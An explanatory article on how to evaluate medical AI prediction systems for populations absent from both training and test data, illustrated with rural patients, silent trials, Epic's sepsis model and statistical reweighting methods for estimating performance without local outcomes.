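# How to evaluate an AI system on populations absent from both training and test data

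## What it means for a population to be missing from both training and test data

Developers of a medical AI system usually start with a collection of past cases, such as records or scans, for which the right answer is already known. They train the system on most of these cases and test it on the rest. If a group of people is missing from the collection, it is missing from both parts, and the final score doesn't measure how well the system works for that group. People in rural America are a good example. They make up about 19% of the US population, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Diagnostic Excellence in Rural Areas* (2026), the proceedings of a workshop. Yet Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, searched fifteen years of literature and found only 26 studies of AI, or of data systems that could support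 it, in rural American health care.

### Why a random split copies the gap

Machine-learning practitioners divide their cases into three sets. The program learns from the training set how a patient's recorded features relate to the outcome, meaning what the patient turned out to have or what happened next. Practitioners use the validation set to choose among versions and settings. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to calculate the published score. Medical statisticians instead use "validation" to mean the testing itself. Internal validation is testing on held-out data from the same source, and external validation is testing on data from a different place, time or group.

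Developers usually split a dataset at random, so the test set resembles the whole dataset, apart from chance variation. If 1% of the patients in the source dataset are farm workers, a test set of 200 will include about two of them, and 13% of the time it will include none. If the source has no farm workers, no test set drawn from it will have any, however large it is and however often the developers redraw it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the training and test sets "independent", since both come from one dataset.

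Held-out cases catch overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its training cases that won't recur. Collins and colleagues showed this using data on 20,207 patients from a trauma trial. They built models to predict death within 28 days from samples of various sizes and scored each model on its own training patients. With small samples, the models' scores for ranking patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for the full data was 0.815. With very large samples, the inflation almost disappeared. More data therefore cures overfitting and makes the score accurate for the population the data came from, but the score still describes only that population.

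Test data from another source helps if it includes the missing population, but often it doesn't, because developers use the same few sources. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 192 datasets used in validation studies of commercial eye-imaging systems. Of these, 45% came from publicly available collections, and Messidor, a family of retinal photographs, appeared eight times. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *All models are local* that researchers tend to choose external datasets for convenience, and that these usually do not represent the people the system is intended for.

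### How people drop out of the data

A case enters a training set only if the patient reaches care, someone records the visit in a usable electronic form, someone establishes the correct answer, and the record is shared outside the institution with permission. Rural patients can be missed at any of these steps.

Brown and Davis report that rural centres still lag behind urban ones in adopting electronic records. At the National Academies workshop, a speaker from a Texas network of rural hospitals complained of mismatched record systems and outdated data. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) add that poorer settings may lack the infrastructure or money to curate data at all, which leaves whole populations and regions out of the data.

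Referral also affects who is missing, because a hospital dataset holds only the people who got to the hospital. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* lists insurance, inflexible work schedules and distance among the reasons some groups have patchier histories and fewer advanced tests. Lyn Behnke, a rural nurse practitioner, told the workshop about a farmer with heart, lung and kidney disease who kept falling. The big hospital was far away, cardiologists were hard to get, insurance approvals took time, and he died. A cardiology dataset is likely to miss a patient like him, or to include him only late in his illness.

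Getting the correct answer for each input is a separate problem, since for many conditions only a specialist can supply it. Jennifer Bacani McKenney, a family physician in Fredonia, Kansas, described an MRI machine that is available only on Sundays, and cardiologists and orthopaedic surgeons who visit once a month. A clinic in that position can collect many inputs but few confirmed diagnoses for them.

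Other people are missing from the data because of equipment or language. Data from phones, wearables and patient portals describe people who own the device, have a connection and can read the screen. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* notes that broadband is uneven in rural and remote regions, and that language and digital literacy further limit access. Even research aimed at places with little equipment mostly happens elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Point of Care Ultrasound (POCUS)*, a review of portable ultrasound for low-resource settings, 45% of the studies took place in the United States and 21% in Canada.

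It is harder to tell how much of a group's absence comes from people refusing consent. Lee and Viswanath (2020), in *Big Data in Context*, say disadvantaged groups distrust these projects partly because they fear for their privacy and worry that their data will be misused. They cite a comparison of 51 US biobanks (stores of biological samples for research) with the census, in which Hispanic and Latino people were 18% of the population but 7% of those enrolled. Some of that difference may be due to people refusing to enroll, and some may be due to people never being invited.

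Some people's data is collected but later removed or obscured. Alderman and colleagues mention curators who remove patients who fit none of the standard categories, or merge small groups into "other". Readers often can't tell who is missing. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 84% of the clinical AI studies gave no breakdown by ethnicity.

The best-known count of such gaps, *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020), is now dated. It covers papers from 2015 to 2019 in which researchers trained diagnostic systems on US patients. Of 74 studies, 56 used at least one group of patients traceable to a particular state. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Pennsylvania came next with 5, and 34 states had none. About 60% of the studies relied solely on the top three states, according to *The Geographic Bias in Medical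 AI Tools* (2020), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

That count shows where the data came from, not that any system failed in Alabama or Wyoming. The other 18 studies used only multi-state groups, which may well have included patients from the 34 states. A state is also a crude unit, since California has many farm towns. Newer reviews have found other gaps. Shiroma and Miller (2025), in *Representation of Rural Older Adults in AI for Health Research*, included 23 papers worldwide. Seven of them studied a wholly rural population, and two of those seven were American. Of the 14 predictive-model papers that Brown and Davis found, only one included a test at a different location. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, found no low-income country represented in 171 studies of deployed systems.

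### The terms, at one rural clinic

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a big city hospital's records to build a system that estimates a patient's chance of an emergency admission in the next 30 days. The company sells the system across the state, including to a clinic in a farming county two hours' drive away. The source population is the city hospital's patients, whose records supply the training and test data. The target population is everyone on whom customers will use the system. The farming county's patients are an absent population because they belong to the target population but have no cases in either dataset.

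How much a population's absence matters depends on how it differs from the population in the source data. Here x denotes a patient's recorded features and y the outcome. Overlap (also called positivity or support) holds if every kind of x in the target population also occurs in the source data. The city hospital's data include hundreds of 78-year-olds with diabetes but may include no farm workers with pesticide poisoning.

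Under covariate shift, the frequency of each kind of case, p(x), changes, but the chance of the outcome for a given kind of case, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, the clinic may see more people over 65 than the hospital does, while a 78-year-old diabetic runs the same risk in both places. Under concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. If the nearest emergency department is two hours away, a doctor may send a borderline patient in before dark, or the patient may decide to stay home, so the same recorded features go with a different chance of admission. Youssef and colleagues think concept shift is normal for systems whose inputs reflect how a hospital organises care. They would want an explanation if a readmission predictor worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

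Whether a difference shows up as missing overlap or as concept shift can depend on what the intake form records. Brown and Davis worry that models built on urban data leave out exposures peculiar to rural life. If the record has a field for pesticide exposure, the city data will visibly lack exposed patients. Without that field, an exposed farmer looks the same in the data as an unexposed office worker of the same age. Overlap then appears to hold, and the difference becomes one in p(y | x). This case is harder to detect, because a clinic can find covariate shift and gaps in overlap by comparing inputs, but it can find concept shift only by checking outcomes.

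Performance has two parts as well. Discrimination is how well the system ranks people with the outcome above people without it. It is commonly measured by the AUC, which is the chance that a random patient who ended up in hospital had a higher predicted risk than a random patient who didn't. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If the system is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% go to hospital. Suppose the true risk in the farming county is twice the prediction for everyone. The system still ranks patients in the right order, so its discrimination can look fine. But about 20 of those 100 patients go to hospital, and a clinic that phones only patients with a predicted risk above 15% calls none of them. Collins and colleagues consider calibration more likely than discrimination to fail when a model is applied to new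 data.

### Four degrees of absence

In the mildest case, the data includes similar people from elsewhere. The farming county is missing, but the source includes farming counties in another state. If overlap holds and the features relate to the outcome in the same way, the score for those other counties also applies to the missing one. Both conditions are hard to check. Youssef and colleagues note that there is no validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two facilities with similar patients can still differ enough in workflow and equipment to impair a model's performance.

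Having inputs but few or no outcomes is worse. The clinic may have years of patient records but few confirmed diagnoses because a cardiologist visits only once a month. An evaluator can check overlap, measure covariate shift, and estimate performance under assumptions about the missing outcomes, but cannot detect concept shift from the inputs alone.

Sometimes a few outcomes exist, perhaps because the clinic ran a silent trial, in which the system works on live cases, staff never see its output, and someone later compares that output with what happened. Youssef and colleagues argue that even small amounts of local data are valuable, and cite a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 using cases from the first few weeks of the pandemic. But a handful of outcomes is not enough both to adapt a model and to measure how well it performs.

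In the most extreme case, the population's records exist only on paper, there are no confirmed answers to check the system's output against, and no dataset includes a comparable group. Evaluators can then only reason about the system itself, deliberately try to make it fail, and limit where people may use it.

### What an untested fifth does to an overall score

Some arithmetic shows how loosely a test constrains the people outside it. Say that groups making up 81% of a system's users supply 10,000 test cases, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points. The other 19% of users, roughly the rural share of the US population, have no test cases. (Brown and Davis put that share at about 18% on another definition; nothing hangs on the difference.) Call the untested group's error rate e. Then:

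overall error = 0.81 × 5% + 0.19 × e = 4.05% + 0.19e

Since e can be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall error can lie anywhere from about 4% to 23%. If the developer collects a hundred times as many cases from the same source, bringing the test set to a million, the margin of error shrinks to 0.04 points, but the full range, including sampling error, only narrows from 19.7 points to 19.1. Relying on the larger test set would be an example of what Lee and Viswanath call "data chauvinism", the faith that a large enough dataset will suffice. The rural clinic is even worse off, because it needs to know e itself, and the test provides no information about e.

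An e of 100% is implausible. Most people would guess something near 5%, or perhaps 10%, and even at 10% the overall error would be just under 6%. But that estimate depends on a guess about e, which is exactly what is in dispute. If someone instead tests 100 fairly chosen rural patients and finds ten errors, the 95% interval for e runs from about 5.5% to 17%, which puts the overall error between roughly 5% and 7.5%. Testing 990,000 more patients from outside this group could not narrow the range this way.

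Evaluators use five approaches to this problem: collecting outcomes from the missing population, estimating performance from what they already know about that population, stress-testing the system, restricting its use to groups it has been tested on, or deploying it with monitoring. Which approach seems sensible depends largely on two disputed questions: whether performance on tested populations predicts performance on untested ones, and whether small and rural clinics can produce the evidence.

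## Testing on outcomes from the population itself

The most direct of the five approaches is to run the system on people from the missing population and compare its predictions with what later happens to them. People who favour this approach think no other can show whether the system works for that population. Their best argument is that only outcomes can reveal concept shift.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, report a likely example from Dutch data on a procedure that replaces a heart valve through a catheter. They built models to predict which patients would die within 30 days, each time training on four hospitals and testing on a fifth. At one hospital 2.7% of patients died, against 3.4% at the other four. To check whether its patients were simply healthier, the researchers reweighted them so that their recorded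 features resembled those of the other hospitals' patients. If the features explained the difference, the reweighted death rate should have been near 3.4%, but it was 2.8%. That hospital had only about 45 deaths, so chance may account for part of the gap, but detecting the gap required data on which of its patients died.

A system can also score well by relying on something that is absent in the new place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUC of 0.78 on a random held-out set. When researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on age, body mass index and other patient traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The random test set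 had the same scanners and ordering habits as the training set, so testing on it could not reveal the problem.

### From internal to leave-one-site-out validation

Tests on outcomes vary in how much the test patients differ from the training patients. They differ least in internal validation, which Collins and colleagues think developers often do badly. A random split leaves less data for training and often too little for testing, and it tempts researchers to redraw the split until the score improves. Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, in which the developer draws a new sample of patients, with replacement, from the full dataset, rebuilds the model on it, and scores that model on both the new sample and the original data. The difference between the two scores measures overfitting. After about 500 repeats, the developer subtracts the average difference from the original model's score.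 This gives a steadier estimate of performance than a random split, but only for the source population.

Temporal validation uses patients from the same place at a different time, usually later. It can show that a model has gone out of date, as happened with EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues give figures from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline and so would not have revealed the change. Temporal validation does little for an absent population, because a hospital that saw no farm workers in 2001 may well have seen none in 2011.

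Geographic validation tests a model on patients from places other than where it was developed. Collins and a co-author tested the Framingham score, a heart-risk calculator that UK guidance then recommended. It overestimated men's risk at every age and brought no net benefit at the treatment thresholds of the time. A result like that is good evidence about the places that supplied the patients, but it is direct evidence about a farming county only if the test included patients from that county.

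Leave-one-site-out validation, which Collins and colleagues call internal-external cross-validation, needs data from several sites. The developer trains the model on all the sites but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every site. ISARIC 4C's developers used this method, leaving out one UK region at a time, to test a model that predicts which adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They had data on 74,944 people, and the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This narrow range suggests that the model would perform similarly in another UK region, but it is much weaker evidence about a kind of hospital that none of the regions contained.

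Collins and colleagues advise against holding back data from one period or region when building a model. Training on patients from an earlier period produces an outdated model, while training on recent patients means testing the model on past ones. They prefer that developers use all the data, leave out each site in turn to see how much performance varies, and then run a separate external study for each population in which the model is intended to be used.

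Few such studies seem to be published. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine-learning articles published from 2010 to 2023. Of 6,459 articles, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation in the title, abstract or keywords, and 232 of those came from the last five years. The share was 21.8% in *The Lancet Digital Health* and 0.9% (3 of 322) in the *Journal of Medical Systems*. The count is rough because the search relied on a few phrases and missed papers that mention external validation only in the main text. The 6,459 articles may also include some with no model to validate.

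Marconi and Cabitza want specialist journals to accept only studies with external validation. Collins and colleagues call that kind of rule outdated, because it pushes developers towards whatever dataset is handy. Van Calster and colleagues add that developers may pick out one favourable result from one setting.

### Replacing external validation, or doing more of it

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose replacing the one-off external test with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and again at intervals. They argue that the external test has become the de facto final test because researchers rarely go on to study a model in real use, and that passing on one or a few datasets gives a model a reputation for being safe and reliable in general. They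 also argue that a model's usefulness depends on what staff do with its predictions. Two hospitals can respond differently to the same risk score, and that difference can be detected only by testing locally.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that no test is final. Patients differ even between hospitals with the same entry criteria. In one study of ovarian tumours, the average age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest centres. Measurements also vary. In another ovarian study, 40 clinicians recorded whether patients were using hormonal therapy, and about 20% of the variation came from which clinician did the assessment, because some asked more thoroughly than others and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Patients and measurements also change over time. Van Calster and colleagues still want more external validation, in many places at once, as well as a local study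 before a hospital starts using a model.

This disagreement matters most for a clinic with few cases, which has to rely on results from elsewhere and would lose the most if researchers stopped producing them. A hospital with plenty of patients would run a local test on either group's advice. Local validation also misses people who never reached the clinic, because its records don't include them, although Youssef and colleagues say that local datasets represent the local population.

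### How a silent trial works

Youssef and colleagues suggest starting with a hospital's past records, if it has them, and then running a silent trial. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The researchers tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, which makes electronic record systems, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system.

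The researchers first matched each input the model needed to a field in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 earlier hospital stays and emergency visits. They froze the model before the trial because, if it changed partway through, the results wouldn't describe any single version. They also calculated the minimum number of patients the study needed.

From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes. The record system stored the scores, and clinicians never saw them. A good log also records the time of each score, the model version, the inputs at that moment and which inputs were missing. Otherwise, an evaluator could mistake a lab result entered later for one the model had when it produced the score.

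Next came the outcomes. The researchers wrote database queries that searched the records for signs of sepsis, and checked 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that the queries worked. They had to decide what counts as sepsis, and tried three definitions:

| Definition of sepsis | Cases among 198,494 encounters | AUC | Cases at the two smallest hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 102 |
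| SEP-1, the basis of US quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 19 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 31 |

Testing on observed outcomes therefore still depends on someone's choice of which outcome to observe. For some systems, the outcomes are also hard to collect. The farming-county clinic wants to predict emergency admissions, which happen at a hospital elsewhere, so it would have to get the outcomes from that hospital or phone the patients.

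At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. Staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one real case. Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model's scores gave doctors new information. The Sepsis-3 AUC did not change when they ignored all scores after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they ignored those after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

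A trial should stop once it has enough outcomes, regardless of how good the results look. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, and these have to come from the absent population itself. Under Sepsis-3, the Boston trial had 5,832 cases, but only 102 came from its two critical access hospitals (a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals). These hospitals reached the minimum only under that definition. Their AUC was 0.89, the same as overall, but they contributed so few cases that it could have been far lower without visibly changing the overall figure.

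Hiding the predictions from staff matters because staff who see a warning may act on it and change the outcome. If they prevent the event, the prediction will look wrong even though it was useful.

### The Epic sepsis model

The history of Epic's sepsis model shows what can happen when hospitals skip this step. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside teams tested it afterwards. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), for example, covers two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so at worst the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. A 2023 study led by Patrick Lyons examined why performance varied across nine hospitals in one network. *Multicenter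 Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Lyons's study as evidence that the complexity of the patients and the local rate of sepsis both affect how well such models work.

One reason Wong and colleagues suggest for the poor results is that the first version used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Youssef and colleagues interpreted this change as Epic's tacit admission that a single model wouldn't work for every hospital.

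Wong and colleagues tested the revised version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The old version had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new one had AUCs of 0.82 at the University of Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the results supported the developer's claim.

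Even so, most of the alerts were false. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

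The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the other 70% means catching about 42% of the total. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how quickly they can run a blood count, so a hospital with a slow laboratory could have more patients whom the model never usefully scores.

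The model did better in the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two large academic centres. The researchers think this is because sepsis that begins outside hospital is easier to predict. This result is a reason not to assume that performance always falls outside large teaching hospitals. But all four systems had tuned the model first, so the study did not test how it performs without tuning. The alerts were also live and may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

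### A New York model in rural counties

Glazer, Lindley and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts*, came closer to testing an absent rural population. Their model predicts which patients will be readmitted or visit an emergency department within 30 days of going home after giving birth. They built it on births in New York City, where its AUC was 0.69, and tested it on 183,836 births in South Carolina and 696,963 in Florida. About 14% of the South Carolina patients and 3% of the Florida patients lived in rural counties, under a strict definition that counts even counties around small cities as urban.

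The table gives the AUC for the original New York model and for the model after the researchers re-estimated every predictor's weight using each state's own outcomes.

| Group | South Carolina, original | South Carolina, re-estimated | Florida, original | Florida, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All births | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Rural residents | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Black patients | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
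| Hispanic patients | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Medicaid patients | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The model ranked people about as well in the new population as in the original one, where its ranking was already mediocre. It did a little worse for rural residents, but that doesn't prove the model suits them less, because people within a subgroup tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank. Even in New York, the AUC was only 0.65 among Black patients and the same among Hispanic patients.

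The New York model predicted too much risk in South Carolina and Florida, especially for the patients it rated most at risk. The rates alone would have suggested the opposite error, since 5.7% of patients went back to hospital in New York, compared with 7.4% in South Carolina, 7.2% in Florida and about 9% among rural residents of both states. The new data also lacked two of the model's risk factors, depression in pregnancy and (in South Carolina) a low Apgar score, a measure of a newborn's condition, but leaving those out can only have lowered the predictions. This is one of the best arguments for collecting outcomes, because comparing them with the predictions revealed an error that neither the rates nor the missing risk factors would have led anyone to expect.

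Once the researchers had outcomes, they could easily fix most of the problem by changing the model's intercept, a single number that moves everyone's predicted risk up or down. Adding rural residence and driving distance to the hospital made almost no difference, contrary to what Glazer and colleagues had expected. However, their calibration plots cover each state as a whole, so they don't show whether the corrected risks were right for rural residents.

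### One average, two groups of patients

Azizmalayeri and colleagues offer a way to break down a state-wide or hospital-wide figure by how similar patients are to the development patients, those from the source hospitals. They use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on the development patients rebuilds the records of similar patients well and those of unusual patients badly, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. The researchers called a new patient dissimilar if the error was larger than for 90% of the development patients. A developer can send the autoencoder to other hospitals without sending any patient records.

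They then scored the heart-valve model separately on similar and dissimilar patients. Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. It has the convenient property that the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for the groups:

overall score = (share similar × score for similar) + (share dissimilar × score for dissimilar)

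In a hypothetical hospital, if 80% of patients are similar and score 0.025, and the other 20% are dissimilar and score 0.065, the overall score is 0.033, which doesn't describe either group.

The data covered 10,693 patients at five hospitals. At every hospital the model did markedly worse on dissimilar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues would adapt the model before using it at the three hospitals where these patients were a substantial share of the total. At the other two, where there were few, the researchers would use the model as it stands and withhold predictions for dissimilar patients. At one hospital, the error rose slowly as patients became less similar, then sharply in the most dissimilar tenth. In an ordinary external test there, the model had appeared to generalise poorly, but much of the poor performance came from differences in the mix of patients.

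The Brier score may account for part of this contrast, because even a perfectly calibrated model scores worse in a group where more people die. A model that gives everyone their group's true average risk scores about 0.029 when 3% die and 0.056 when 6% die. The AUC doesn't have this problem and also differed between the groups, so the gap is probably real, but its size is hard to judge.

Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, found a starker case at three Dutch hospitals. Their models predict whether a patient who leaves intensive care will return or die within seven days. One of the hospitals, Maasstad, does no heart surgery, so its model's training data included no heart-surgery patients. When the researchers tested that model at an Amsterdam university hospital, the average predicted risk was 6.8%, fairly close to the actual rate of 5.9%.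 But this average combined two larger errors that partly cancelled out. The model predicted 6.0% for heart-surgery patients, whose actual rate was 2.2%, and 7.6% for everyone else, whose actual rate was 9.2%.

Having the right kind of patient in the training data didn't guarantee better predictions either. The third hospital does perform heart surgery, yet its model predicted 8.5% for the same Amsterdam patients, an even larger error. Unfamiliarity was also a weaker predictor of poor performance here than in the heart-valve study. Dam and colleagues also used an autoencoder, and at the university hospital the models from the other two hospitals performed about equally well across most of the range of unfamiliarity, with a clear drop only for the most unusual 1% of patients. An autoencoder can identify patients whose data look unusual, but checking whether the model fails them requires outcomes.

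### One external site is not the next one

Even if the system passes its test in the farming county, evidence from COVID-19 suggests that the next county, which still has no outcomes, learns very little from the result. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of one model for predicting deaths in hospital, with 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new place, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the next hospital might see less than a quarter of the deaths the model predicted, or nearly twice as many.

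Defenders of outcome testing accept this. Collins and colleagues write that each good external result makes success in untested settings more likely, but that "clearly there is no guarantee". Van Calster and colleagues say much the same of a model that has done well in tens of places. The defenders' better reply is that the interval is useful. A hospital that knows the ratio could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 knows to check the predicted risks before trusting them, and the interval can only be estimated from outcomes at many sites.

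That reply works if the next site resembles those researchers have already tested. A prediction interval from 24 groups of hospital patients describes what to expect from a 25th group of the same general kind. If none of the 24 groups came from a rural clinic, the interval may be too narrow for one, and nobody can tell by how much. The clinic needs its own outcome data, and must judge the system some other way until it has them.

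## Estimating performance before any local outcomes exist

A clinic that has no outcomes for its patients usually has their records. If a hospital elsewhere has both records and outcomes for similar patients, an evaluator can combine the hospital's data with the clinic's records to estimate how well a system will perform at the clinic. This costs far less than collecting outcomes, and the estimate is ready when the clinic has to decide whether to use the system, whereas testing a five-year survival model on new patients would take five years.

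People who favour this approach also point out that the clinic has to make decisions before local outcomes exist. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) discuss a clinic that treats men and women but has trial results only for men. They write that the clinic must still choose what to offer the women, because "avoidance of a decision is still a decision".

### Reweighting the source results

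Suppose the city hospital's system gets 4% of younger patients wrong and 12% of older ones. The hospital's test set is 80% younger patients, so the overall error is:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%

At the farming-county clinic, 70% of patients are older. If the error rate within each age group is the same in both places, the clinic should expect:

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 12% = 9.6%

The only local information in this estimate is the patients' ages.

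An evaluator can get the same answer by weighting the hospital's test cases. Let p(x) be the share of hospital patients with features x, and q(x) the share of clinic patients with those features. Then:

clinic error = sum of q(x) × error(x) = sum of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × error(x)

The ratio in square brackets is the weight, which is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 for younger patients and 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 for older ones. In a test set of 1,000, the system makes 32 errors among the 800 younger patients and 24 among the 200 older ones. The weighted total is 32 × 0.375 + 24 × 3.5 = 96 errors per 1,000, or 9.6%. This estimate is less precise because the 200 older patients now carry 70% of the weight. The margin of error grows from about 1.4 percentage points to 3.2.

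Real records have dozens of features, and most combinations occur once or never, so the evaluator can't count these shares directly. The evaluator instead pools the two sets of records and trains a model to predict which place each record came from. Hospital patients who look more like clinic patients get larger weights. The evaluator can also use the hospital data to model how expected error depends on the features, then average the predicted error over the clinic's records. Some estimators combine the two methods and, with enough data, give the right answer if either model is right.

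Both methods rest on the same two assumptions. The first is overlap, because the weight q(x) / p(x) is undefined where p(x) is zero. The second is no concept shift, meaning that the chance of the outcome for a given x is the same in both populations. The system's error rate for that x is then also the same, because its prediction depends only on x. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, note that an evaluator can in principle check overlap, though this is hard with many features. Checking for concept shift requires outcomes from the target population.

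Reweighting can change estimated performance a lot. In *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) used data from one of two large American screening trials to build a model that predicts who will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. They then estimated its performance among everyone in the United States who met that trial's age and smoking criteria, represented by 219 people from a national health survey. About 20% of the survey group had diabetes, compared with 9% of the trial participants, and 28% had heart disease, compared with 12% to 13%.

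In the trials, the model flagged 61% of the people who went on to get cancer and 33% of those who didn't. For the national population, the estimates were about 84% and 59%. A likely reason for the higher rates is that more people in a higher-risk population exceed a fixed threshold, whether or not they get cancer. The AUC barely changed. A screening programme that planned its follow-up scans from the trial figures could have far too little capacity. But the national estimates used no cancer outcomes from that population, so their accuracy depends on the two assumptions.

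### When part of the target population is missing from the source

Now suppose 20% of the clinic's patients are farm workers with pesticide exposure, and the hospital's data include nobody like them. Of the clinic's other patients, the younger ones make up 30% of the total and the older ones 50%. If e is the error rate among the exposed farm workers, then:

clinic error = 0.3 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% + 0.2 × e = 7.2% + 0.2e

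When e is unknown, as in the earlier rural example, the clinic's error can be anywhere from 7.2% to 27.2%, no matter how much data the hospital adds.

Pooling several studies can help. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that each kind of patient then needs to appear in only one of them. A single study of pesticide-exposed workers would restore overlap here, but the evaluator would still have to assume that exposed workers in that study and in the farming county had the same risks.

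Zivich and colleagues describe three ways to proceed when no such study exists. One is to restrict the target population to the kinds of patients who occur in the source. In the clinic example, this excludes the farm workers, and the estimate for the other 80% of patients is 7.2% / 0.8 = 9%. The lung-cancer researchers did something similar when they defined their target population by a trial's entry criteria. The restricted estimate is not misleading if the clinic then uses the system only for the patients it covers. But the farm workers still need care, and offering a useful system to everyone else may widen the gap between the two groups.

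Alternatively, the evaluator can drop pesticide exposure, the variable causing the problem, and weight the error rates by age alone. If half the farm workers are young, 40% of the clinic's patients are younger and 60% are older, so the estimated error rate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.8%. This estimate covers the whole clinic, but it assumes that exposure makes no difference to the error rate. An evaluator who included exposure because it probably matters has little justification for dropping it.

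The third way is to bring in outside knowledge. Toxicologists and studies of other exposed workers might suggest that the error rate in this group is between 10% and 25%. The clinic's error rate would then be between 9.2% and 12.2%. Zivich and colleagues build a simulation model of the missing group and rerun the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the unknown quantities from a range of plausible values. The spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are.

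The researchers tested all three methods on data from a trial of text messages that offered people either a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections or testing at a walk-in clinic. They removed the women from the data, then estimated the kits' effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. They kept the women's results to check the estimates. Restricting the estimate to men and dropping gender both overestimated the benefit, because the kits worked better for men. Adding accurate outside knowledge gave almost the right answer, but when they reversed the direction of that knowledge, the estimate was too high again.

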